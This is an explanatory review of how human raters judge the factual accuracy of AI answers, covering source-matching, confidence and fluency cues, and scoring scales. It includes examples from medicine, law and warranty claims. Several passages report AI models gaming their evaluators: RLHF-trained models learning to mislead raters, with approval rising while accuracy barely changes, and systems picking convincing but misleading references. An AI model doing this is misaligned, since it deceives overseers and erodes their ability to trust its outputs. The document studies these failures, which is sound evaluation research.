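Researchers sometimes supply a document even when the raters know the field. Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested whether training AI models further on scientific papers made their explanations more accurate, and found that overall it did not. To test their automatic checkers, they recruited two people in each of five broad fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. These near-experts judged 958 claims from AI explanations of 50 scientific concepts. They first decided whether a claim was worth checking scientifically, then whether it was factual according to a survey paper and extracts from web searches.

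Even with the same evidence, the raters agreed on factuality only 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. Agreement was highest in the life sciences (kappa 0.57) and barely above chance in the arts and humanities (0.06). The raters also often disagreed on whether a claim was worth checking (0.29). The researchers note that a bachelor's degree may not be enough for highly specialized concepts. With only two raters per field, one unusually strict rater could account for much of a field's low agreement.

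Whether a claim passes can also depend on which document it is checked against, even when the raters are qualified. An automatic checker that used web search results agreed with the raters on 69% of claims (kappa 0.27), while one that used only the survey paper agreed on 61% (kappa 0.05). The web-based checker isn't necessarily better, because the raters had relied mainly on the same web extracts. Some of the web evidence came from social media. Across 15,000 AI explanations, the two checkers' scores correlated at only 0.22.

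### What a match leaves open

The source itself may be wrong, for instance because it is out of date. *DeepFact* found that newer research had overtaken the study behind a claim about attention deficit drugs. The source may also represent only one side of a dispute. A rater who compares a claim with one document cannot notice either problem, and a good match may make the claim look better established than it is.

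The problem is worse when the AI system chooses the source. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training method rewards a system for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and expected the problem to worsen in more capable systems. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. A chatbot could support its warning about macrolides by citing only the label's list of contraindications and leaving out the table that lists "select macrolide antibiotics".

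Comparing technical texts also takes expertise. The two doctors who checked AI answers against Cochrane reviews often disagreed, even though they had the right review. A lay rater would face the same difficulty with the study of older statin users, which seems to fit the 3.7% claim but does not settle it. Judging whether a source supports claims like these requires much of the knowledge needed to judge whether they are true.

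The defense of proxy checks is that a reliable answer to a narrow question can be worth more than a guess at a broad one. This depends on two numbers. Let q be how often the rater judges support correctly, and s how often support and truth coincide for the claims in question. If the two kinds of error are independent, the rater's verdict on support matches the truth with probability

qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

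where the last term covers cases in which two errors cancel out. Suppose a lay rater who tries to judge truth directly is right 65% of the time. With good sources and readable text, q and s might both be 0.9, and the verdict on support would match the truth 82% of the time. If the subject is disputed and s falls to 0.6, the figure drops to 58%, and the direct guess is better. If the sources are good but the text is so technical that q falls to 0.7, it is 66%, and the proxy gains almost nothing.

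The narrow question is also quicker to answer. With practice, the raters trained by Rashkin and colleagues needed an average of 73 seconds for a chatbot answer and a little over four minutes for a news summary. Mistakes are easier to trace as well, because a second person can open the same passage and see why the rater accepted the claim, which isn't possible if the rater simply thought it sounded right.

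Separating support from truth also lets a project use its experts where they are most needed. Rashkin and colleagues call checking against a known source "necessary but not sufficient", so experts can vet the source itself. In the drug example, a pharmacist could confirm once that the label is current, add a note that azithromycin is an exception to the macrolide warning, and mark which trial figures apply to simvastatin alone. Lay raters could then compare hundreds of answers with the annotated label and send the pharmacist any claim it does not address.

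## Judging by confidence, fluency and reputation

Lay raters often have no reference, such as an annotated drug label, to check a claim against and no expert, such as a pharmacist, to ask. They can still go by indirect signs, such as how sure an answer sounds, whether other sources agree with it and the system's reputation. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who use AI for self-diagnosis, notes that these users have few independent ways to check a recommendation, which makes them easier to sway.

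### Goldman's novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Goldman's novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust their own opinions enough to settle the dispute.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from UK lawyers and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the same legal questions. One question was from a homeowner whose council had rejected a metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying with the council and cited sections of two planning Acts. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain requirements, which limit its height but not its material or color, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Both answers are clear and cite legislation, and most people could not tell from reading them which was right.

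Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if only people with the relevant expertise can check it and "exoteric" if a novice can. A statement can change from one to the other. Most people today cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. For a lay rater with no label to consult, all four sentences of the drug answer are esoteric.

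Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

### Applying the list to a chatbot

A novice usually can't judge an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises take expertise to check. Goldman suggests that a novice can still learn something from how experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Speed and smoothness are weaker signs of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

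Normally, no opponent exposes the weak points in a chatbot's answer, although researchers have tried having AI systems debate each other. The answer is also likely to read smoothly whether or not it is right. A lay rater can see from the "therefore" in the drug answer that the chatbot has given a reason, but can't tell whether that reason is true or supports the advice.

Agreement from other experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that counting the followers adds nothing. Let X(H) mean that one expert believes claim H, and Y(H) that a second expert does. The second opinion adds support for H only if

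P(Y(H) | X(H) and H is true) > P(Y(H) | X(H) and H is false)

In other words, the second expert has to be less likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong.

A second chatbot's agreement adds little evidence if both chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a chatbot asserts such claims 90% of the time if they are true and 30% of the time if they are false. Its assertion raises the chance to 75%. Agreement from a fully independent chatbot with the same rates would raise it to 90%. But if the second chatbot was trained on many of the same web pages, and agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 80% of the time when the first is wrong, its agreement raises the chance only to 78%. Lay raters rarely know how independent two chatbots are, and asking one chatbot twice is probably worse.

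Judging by credentials only partly works for AI systems. Goldman treats a degree or a license as a sign that established experts think someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its score on an exam or benchmark. Such a score is an average over many questions, so it is weak evidence about a single claim on an unusual drug combination. Mistakes in the official answers also make the score less accurate, and they were common in parts of Humanity's Last Exam. In many rating projects, the rater doesn't know which system wrote the answer and so can't look up its score.

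A source's interests can be easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI developers have a commercial interest in answers that users like, and many train their systems on people's approval. This is a reason to be cautious about all of a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't help a rater work out which of four sentences is false.

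### Track records and feedback

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Someone who can't repair a car can still see whether a mechanic's repairs work. A lay person can judge a chatbot this way only on answers they can eventually check. A patient who takes both drugs and feels fine has learned almost nothing about whether the 3.7% figure is right.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from an assistant's record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. Intuition was little help, since 90 students who tried the questions beforehand got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and answered those five again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first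 four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. They used the fifth conversation to test how much that record mattered.

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. People tended to rely on the assistant from the start rather than gradually come to trust it as it built a good record, and they became more skeptical only when they saw it make mistakes.

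Track records can therefore work as Goldman hoped, but only if someone gives raters the right answers, which most lay raters never receive. Real systems are also harder to learn about than assistants that are always right or always wrong. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time will still get five answers in a row right about a third of the time, and its record on easy questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy on hard ones.

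### Confident text and missed errors

Without feedback, raters may rely on tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how tone affects the errors raters notice. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some outputs, they also told the models to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and for others to use simple or complex language.

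Crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, marked errors in 1,500 outputs. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers annotated a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals to answer.

| Extra instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
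| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers marked errors too rarely in every kind of text, especially in assertive text. They marked errors about three times as often in cautious outputs as in assertive ones, while the researchers marked errors twice as often in the assertive ones. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' ratings could wrongly conclude that telling a model to sound authoritative makes it more accurate.

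It is less certain that assertive text really contained more errors. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer facts to get wrong. Hosking and colleagues were testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But even if the two kinds of text were equally accurate, the crowd should not have found three times as many errors in one as in the other.

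A bad overall impression can also affect judgments of fact. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an output that answered a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these outputs as irrelevant but also marked more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a similar effect of tone in AI explanations of moral judgments. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, which would reduce a 50% chance of reporting one to 38%. Self-reported trust hardly changed, so asking raters how much they trusted the text would not have revealed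 this effect. The estimate includes explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

The kind of error mattered more than the tone. Readers reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out a crucial step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Moral judgments differ from questions about drugs, but omissions are probably hard to spot in both. For instance, a reader couldn't tell from the warning about macrolides alone that azithromycin is an exception.

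### Lay trust in medical and legal answers

Lay people's approval of medical answers can be a very weak sign of accuracy. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 96 lay people answers to real patients' questions from an online health service, some written by doctors and others by GPT-3. The researchers had sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy using four physicians' judgments. The lay people, who did not know the source of each answer, called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

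Of the 150 AI answers that the physicians judged, 56% were in the high-accuracy group. If lay people had judged all 150 at the same rates, an answer they called valid would have had a 58% chance of being in that group, barely above the 56% for all answers. An answer they rejected would have had a 33% chance. Rejections were therefore more informative, but they were rare. Some "low-accuracy" answers may have been only doubtful, since an answer could be placed in that group if most of the physicians chose "maybe".

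Readability may partly explain the doctors' lower scores. When lay people rated how well they understood the answers, doctors scored 3.97 out of 5 and GPT-3 about 4.5. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), survey respondents said that clear explanations and an objective tone increased their trust in AI answers. Clear writing makes an answer more useful, but false answers can be just as clear.

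Schneiders and colleagues found a similar preference in law. People rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on advice about traffic, planning and property. When they did not know the source, ChatGPT's advice averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74 in one group, and 7.08 and 6.82 in a second. When the researchers named the source, the scores were 7.42 and 7.30, too close to show a preference. The differences were small, and because nobody scored the advice for accuracy, the study does not show that people preferred worse advice.

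Knowing the source can also affect experts' ratings. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them as less accurate than the doctors' answers. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the groups were different people, but it supports the usual practice of hiding the source. Hiding it also prevents raters from using a system's reputation, even when that reputation is deserved.

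### Raters and models trained on approval

The tone of AI text depends partly on what raters have rewarded. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce output that people rate highly, usually with an automatic scorer that imitates the raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined how this training affects raters' accuracy.

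In one task, 35 experienced readers judged a model's answers to questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, but did not have time to read it all. In the other task, ten students experienced in the programming language Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

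Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a scorer that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other using a scorer that had learned from people's judgments of answers to this kind of question. For programming, they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, because a trial had shown that raters relied on such tests.

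| Task and scorer | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely increased. After training with the task-specific scorer, raters were wrong more than half the time. They put in at least as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

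The scorer seems to have been the main cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. That comparison used 160 of the original 250 questions for each task.

These raters lacked time more than training. The effect might be larger in specialist fields, where raters often lack both, but the study did not test this. It also used small models that are now several generations old, so its percentages are not estimates for current chatbots.

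### Why training weakens a cue

A cue such as a confident tone is informative only if it is more common in true statements than in false ones. Bayes' rule gives the effect as

odds of truth after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | true) / P(cue | false)

Suppose that in ordinary writing, 80% of true statements and 40% of false ones sound confident. True statements are then twice as likely to sound confident, so a confident tone raises the probability that a statement is true from 50% to 67%. A developer then trains a model on ratings from people who like a confident tone and often can't tell which statements are false. This training rewards confidence in true and false statements alike. If the figures rise to 95% and 90%, a confident tone raises the probability only from 50% to 51%. A rater who still relies on the old figures will trust the model far too much.

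Goldman cites Scott Brewer's point that a human expert's demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in legal systems where each side hires its own expert witnesses. RLHF can unintentionally create similar pressure to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, so training on those scores could easily make a model more assertive. At a given level of quality, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, also sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models, which learned from preference scores in a different way. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

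Training weakens a cue less when a model can produce it only by being right. For example, a correct prediction that anyone can check later is hard to fake. A citation is easier to fake because it can look impressive even when it doesn't support the claim, but a rater can check it by opening the source.

### When surface cues are informative

The argument for using surface cues is that carelessness tends to show. A writer who contradicts one sentence in the next may also have been careless with the facts. When two statements contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, however the model was trained. The readers in Park and colleagues' study caught most contradictions.

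In Hosking and colleagues' study, the researchers found fewer factual errors in complex language than in simple language, but the difference could easily be chance. Their percentages fit 11 errors in 59 outputs and 15 in 60. Even if complexity is a useful cue to accuracy, the study's crowd raters would have gained little from it, because their own error rates hardly varied with complexity.

Lay raters also respond to more than style. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had one AI model write two long factual answers to each question, then planted errors in one of them. Non-expert raters called 18% of the pairs ties and, in the rest, preferred the answer without planted errors 77% of the time. Since the same model wrote both answers, style probably helped little, and the raters must have noticed many of the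 errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, though.

Surface cues work best for comparing systems of very different quality, but a cue that works there may not help in judging claims from a single system. Suppose an old system is accurate on 60% of claims and fluent on 50%, while a new one is accurate on 90% and fluent on 95%. Suppose also that fluency is unrelated to accuracy within each system. In a mixture with equal numbers of claims from both, 80% of the fluent claims are accurate, compared with 63% of the others, because fluent claims are more likely to come from the new system. For someone who uses only the new system, a claim is 90% likely to be accurate whether it is fluent or not.

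A cue is therefore worth using only if it separates true claims from false ones in the output the rater is judging. Tone could do this if a chatbot hedged more often when it was wrong. Tone doesn't help with the drug answer, because the true sentence and the three faulty ones sound equally sure. A project can test a cue on hidden test items by comparing how often claims with and without it are true. It would have to repeat the test for each new model, since further training can change the result.

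## Rating the overall meaning or every exact fact

A rater who notices a problem in an answer still has to decide how much it matters, and two standards conflict on this. Semantic alignment is how closely the overall meaning of an output matches a source or reference answer, so a wrong detail lowers the rating only slightly if the overall meaning is still right. Under strict fidelity, any wrong or unsupported detail is an error, however good the rest of the answer is.

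### Four ways to score one answer

Most rating scales are versions of these four:

- Graded match of meaning: the rater places the output on a ladder from "no match" to "perfect match" with a reference answer.
- Yes or no: the output passes only if nothing in it is wrong.
- Share of correct claims: the rater judges each claim, and the score is the proportion that are right.
- Weighted errors: the rater marks each error and its severity, and the penalties add up.

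Three of these have formulas. Let c₁, …, cₙ be the verdicts on an answer's n claims, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let wᵢ be the penalty for getting claim i wrong. The yes-or-no score is min(c₁, …, cₙ), the share of correct claims is (c₁ + … + cₙ)/n, and the weighted penalty is the sum of wᵢ(1 − cᵢ).

Suppose the reference for the drug answer is "No. Clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels and can cause muscle damage." Suppose also that a minor error loses one point and a major error loses five, and that the invented percentage counts as wrong.

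| Scale | Score for the drug answer |
|---|---|
| Graded match of meaning, 0 to 1 | 0.8, or 0.6 if the rater sees a major error |
| Yes or no | Fail |
| Share of correct claims | 25%, or 57% if the claims are smaller |
| Weighted errors, where 0 is perfect | 11 points, or 15 if the reader is a doctor |

The graded score is high because the chatbot conveys everything in the reference. It warns against the combination and mentions both the raised drug levels and the muscle damage.

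The share of correct claims depends on how someone splits the answer. One of the four sentences is entirely right, which gives 25%. But the warning about macrolides is right about clarithromycin and erythromycin and wrong about azithromycin, and the last sentence gives a real side effect with an invented rate. If these claims are counted separately, four of the answer's seven claims are right, or about 57%.

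The weighted score depends on the reader. If the advice is for a patient, a pharmacist might rate the wrong enzyme as a minor error, because the patient will never use that detail, and the other two errors as major, for a total of 11 points. A doctor might use the enzyme to work out which other drugs are safe with simvastatin, so for that reader the same error is major and the total rises to 15.

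### Telling a rewording from an error

All four scales require the rater to know when a change in wording changes the meaning. A lay rater can see that "CYP2D6" and "3A" both differ from the drug label's "CYP3A4", but can't tell that only "CYP2D6" is an error.

Suppose a set of answers contains 100 technical terms that differ from the reference, of which 80 are harmless rewordings and 20 are errors. A lay rater who cannot tell them apart has three options:

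| Approach | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every difference | 80 | 0 |
| Accept every difference | 0 | 20 |
| Guess by tossing a coin | 40 | 10 |

Stricter instructions lead this rater to raise more false alarms, and more lenient ones lead to more missed errors. To reduce both, the rater needs to know the terms. A pharmacist could put some of that knowledge in a glossary, listing the accepted names for each drug and enzyme in an afternoon. A glossary is less useful when a qualifier such as "any" or "select" changes, because the words are familiar but the rater has to know which drugs they cover.

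Judging how serious an error is also takes expertise. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of machine translation, defines an error for its raters as minor if the style, grammar or word choice could be better, and as major if it seriously changes the meaning, makes the text hard to read or makes it less useful. A lay rater can apply these definitions to a clumsy sentence but not to one that names the wrong enzyme, because deciding whether the meaning has "seriously" changed requires knowing the consequences of the change.

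An earlier translation study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), leaves out the "critical" level that many such schemes place above "major", on the grounds that critical errors are those that do disproportionate harm in a particular application and so have no general definition. It does include a "neutral" level, which lets raters record a personal objection without lowering the score. Projects that use severity marks often hire specialists to make them. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), professional translators and linguists marked the errors, with only one person per language.

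### Matching the intended repair

Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a small AI model on about two million car warranty claims. Each claim contains a technician's notes on the customer's complaint, the cause and the repair. The model reads the complaint and the cause and writes the repair note, to help the staff who approve claims decide faster. The aim was to match the meaning of the technician's note, because technicians use shorthand and make spelling mistakes, so requiring the same words would be pointless.

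People scored each output by whether it conveyed the same repair as the technician's note:

| Score | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Perfect match | Covers every repair, with nothing missing or wrong |
| 0.8 | Strong match | Minor omissions or rewording, no major errors |
| 0.6 | Partial match | Some key repairs, but important parts missing |
| 0.4 | Weak match | Only a few relevant repairs or fragments |
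| 0.2 | Minimal match | Largely irrelevant or wrong |
| 0.0 | No match | Unrelated or invalid |

An output counted as accurate if it scored at least 0.8. The trained model reached 81.5% accuracy on 200 claims, and 92.0% on those whose notes were clear and consistent. Mo and colleagues do not report how many people scored the outputs or what they knew about cars.

That omission matters because of the line between 0.8 and 0.6, which depends on what counts as a "major" error. The researchers' own review of low-scoring outputs shows how hard this can be to see:

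| Technician's repair | Model's repair | Researchers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Replace panoramic roof track and shade assembly | Replace sunroof assembly | Same general repair, less specific |
| Reseal timing cover | Replace timing cover | Wrong action |
| Remove and replace oil filter adapter | Remove and replace oil cooler | Wrong part |

The sunroof pair shares the least wording, but its difference is the most forgivable. The timing-cover pair differs by one short verb, but the two jobs need different labor and parts. A lay rater who judges by similarity of wording would probably rank these outputs in the wrong order.

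Everyday knowledge can also mislead. In the 2,953 claims for tires with signs of sidewall damage, technicians had repaired only four tires, because sidewall punctures generally require a new tire. The trained model suggested one repair, while two general-purpose models suggested 262 and 65, apparently drawing on the common idea that punctures can be patched. A lay rater who believes this might accept "repair tire" as a strong match for "replace tire".

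The review covered the 81 outputs, out of 1,500, that an AI judge had scored below 0.8. In 19 of them the model had given the right repair in other words, and in 16 it had been either more specific or less specific than the technician. The other 46 were real errors: 17 omitted a repair, six gave the wrong action and 23 named the wrong part. The AI judge failed only 5.4% of the 1,500 outputs, while people had failed 18.5% of the 200. If the two sets are similar, the judge passed many outputs that people would reject, and those outputs were not in the review.

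A graded scale suits this task because a person approves each claim and can correct it. It would suit an automatic cost estimate much less well, because Mo and colleagues warn that confusing resealing with replacement can badly distort the expected cost, even when the model identifies the right part of the car.

### Whole texts and single clauses

A rater can score meaning by reading the whole text, but has to check each claim to find every error. Krishna and colleagues found that raters agreed more closely when they judged single clauses than when they judged whole summaries. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, for summaries of science fiction stories and of biomedical articles, but clause-level rating made the estimates more precise. For the biomedical summaries, the average uncertainty in the correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.15 with clause-level ratings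 and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings.

Part of the closer agreement could come from averaging alone. Suppose several raters score a summary of 25 clauses without reading it, giving each clause an 80% chance of being marked correct. Their scores would have a standard deviation of about 8 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 7.8 that Krishna and colleagues report for real raters. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that raters objected to the same clauses. But the real raters were certainly not guessing. In a separate test on the stories, with errors planted in half of the clauses, raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly.

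Krishna and colleagues gave every clause equal weight and list this as a limitation, since some clauses matter more than others. In a medical summary, for example, clauses about the patients, the treatment and the outcome are critical. They also caution that checking a random half of the clauses may work poorly for summaries with few errors. Under a yes-or-no rule, a rater who checks a random half of a summary with one wrong clause will miss the error half the time and pass the summary.

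*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same choice on medical answers. Six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, written by doctors or by one of two AI models, both as a whole and sentence by sentence. The table gives the physicians' agreement as Randolph's kappa.

| Quality judged | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence | Sentence verdicts combined into one |
|---|---|---|---|
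| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues combined the sentence ratings by failing an answer on correctness if any sentence was incorrect, but passing it on relevance or risks if any sentence was good enough. They suggest that a rater can check a fact within a single sentence but needs the whole answer to judge relevance or notice a missing warning. The physicians took nearly eight minutes per answer when rating sentences and four when rating whole answers.

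The high figures for correctness call for some caution. Randolph's kappa is high whenever raters call nearly every sentence correct, because its formula treats every category as equally likely by chance. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because agreement on relevance fell so far.

### Do raters apply the strict rule?

Many tests of automatic checkers use one human verdict per summary, on the assumption that raters pass a summary only if every sentence is faithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether raters follow that rule. They hypothesized that raters under mental strain form an overall impression and pass a summary when most of it is right.

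They used four collections of summaries and other AI-written texts. None came with human verdicts on individual sentences, so they had five AI models judge each sentence against the source. They combined each model's verdicts in two ways, by taking the minimum (the strict rule) and by taking the average, and measured which correlated better with the human verdict on the whole text.

If raters were strict and the AI judges perfect, the minimum would correlate perfectly with the human verdicts. The average would do worse. For summaries of M sentences, each with an independent chance p of being faithful, its correlation would be

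√[M p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))]

With three sentences and p = 0.8, that is 0.89. But real AI judges make mistakes, and a single false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 while barely changing the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many mistakes the judges could make before the average would do better than the minimum even with strict raters. They then checked the judges by hand on 25 texts from each collection.

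| Collection | Judges for which the average fit better | Passed texts with a sentence that all five judges rejected | Rejected sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The average did better for every judge on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but the other two collections, where some of the differences were tiny, give only partial support. Zhang and colleagues point out that a tiny difference does not prove raters were strict. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the average did better by only 0.03 even when 60% of the verdicts followed the lenient rule.

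The two collections with the clearest results are also weak evidence about raters. No rater judged the HaluEval summaries. HaluEval assumed that 10,000 existing news summaries were faithful and used ChatGPT to write 10,000 false ones. That assumption was wrong, since some of the "faithful" summaries contain errors such as stray website text, but these errors are not evidence of how people combine verdicts on individual sentences.

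AggreFact-Other includes fragments that are hard to judge. In the hand-checked sample, 54% of its sentences were too unclear to label, leaving 28 sentences. For two of the five AI judges, the human verdicts fit the average less well than an even looser rule, under which a text passes if any of its sentences is faithful. Real averaging should not produce this, so noise in the data may explain part of the result.

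The check on the AI judges is less conclusive than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Every judge's estimated error rate was below the calculated limit, but in the paper's detailed figures the upper end of the confidence interval exceeds the limit for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that the confidence intervals were below the limit.

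Many of the human verdicts were based on specific errors rather than overall impressions. For some of the summaries in AggreFact-CNN, people had marked individual errors, and researchers later failed any summary with a mark. If such a summary passed despite an error, the rater probably missed it.

Missed errors can produce the same pattern as averaging. For the three-sentence summaries with p = 0.8, a rater who applies the strict rule but overlooks half of all errors would pass half of the summaries with one error and a quarter of those with two. Even with perfect AI judges, the rater's verdicts would have a correlation of 0.63 with the average and 0.62 with the minimum. The test would therefore wrongly classify a careless or poorly informed rater as lenient. This matters because clearer instructions might correct leniency but would not help a lay rater recognize a wrong enzyme.

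The manual review is better evidence than the correlations. Reviewers confirmed errors in 61 of the 78 sentences that all five AI judges had rejected in texts with a passing verdict. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, whereas according to the article the team was six games from winning the title. The reviewers were the researchers themselves, and they knew that every sentence had been flagged as suspicious. Even so, errors of this kind are easy to confirm against the source, and the review shows that texts with a passing verdict often contain them.

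The same thing happens within sentences. Zhang and colleagues split about 10,000 sentences that already had human verdicts into smaller claims. All five AI judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences people had passed in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. Of 20 such sentences checked by hand, nine contained a real error. One gave a council resolution's number as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, and another reported "the ayes have it" as unanimous support.

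The study did not vary the raters' expertise, so it cannot show whether lay raters average more than experts do. Experts' verdicts are affected too. More than half of the AggreFact-Other texts come from EXPERTQA, in which people judged answers in their own fields, and experts had labeled one of the two sets of sentences.

### Harmless additions and ambiguous wording

Some departures from a source are harmless, but a strict yes-or-no scale treats them like any other error. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave raters more options for judging AI summaries of short passages. Raters labelled a detail that the passage did not support "benign" if it was true or a reasonable inference that a reader would accept, "unwanted" if it was neither, and "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was an error. Each summary received the worst label given to any of its details.

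How systems compare depends on which labels count as errors. The table shows the share of summaries with an error under three rules, for three of the ten systems.

| System | Unwanted only | Also questionable | Also benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Phi-3-mini | 64% | 74% | 79% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks clearly better than Phi-3-mini when only unwanted details count against a system, but slightly worse when everything counts, because Claude often added true information. The percentages are consistent with 61 summaries per system, so Claude did worse by only three summaries under the strictest rule, which could be chance. Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic checkers disagreed, so the rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary text.

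The extra labels made agreement harder. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, but 0.58 once "questionable" became a separate category and benign details counted as consistent. Both figures are from after the raters discussed their disagreements. Before that, alpha was sometimes as low as zero, although most of the raters specialized in detecting this kind of error.

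The raters were not specialists in the subjects of the passages, yet to label an added detail "benign" they had to know it was true. In a trial run, raters struggled with the terminology of European sports they did not follow, so Bao and colleagues removed those passages. That was sensible for a general test, but those passages would have shown how lay raters cope with unfamiliar subjects. As with additions to a reference answer, a lay rater who cannot check a detail has to guess or label it questionable.

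Other disagreements come from ambiguous wording. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls a summary ambiguous if it can correctly be read in more than one way and is faithful to the source on one reading but unfaithful on another. For example, a news summary said Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump had commented on both, or that Merkel spoke after his comments on climate change and after Brexit, and only one of these readings matches the article.

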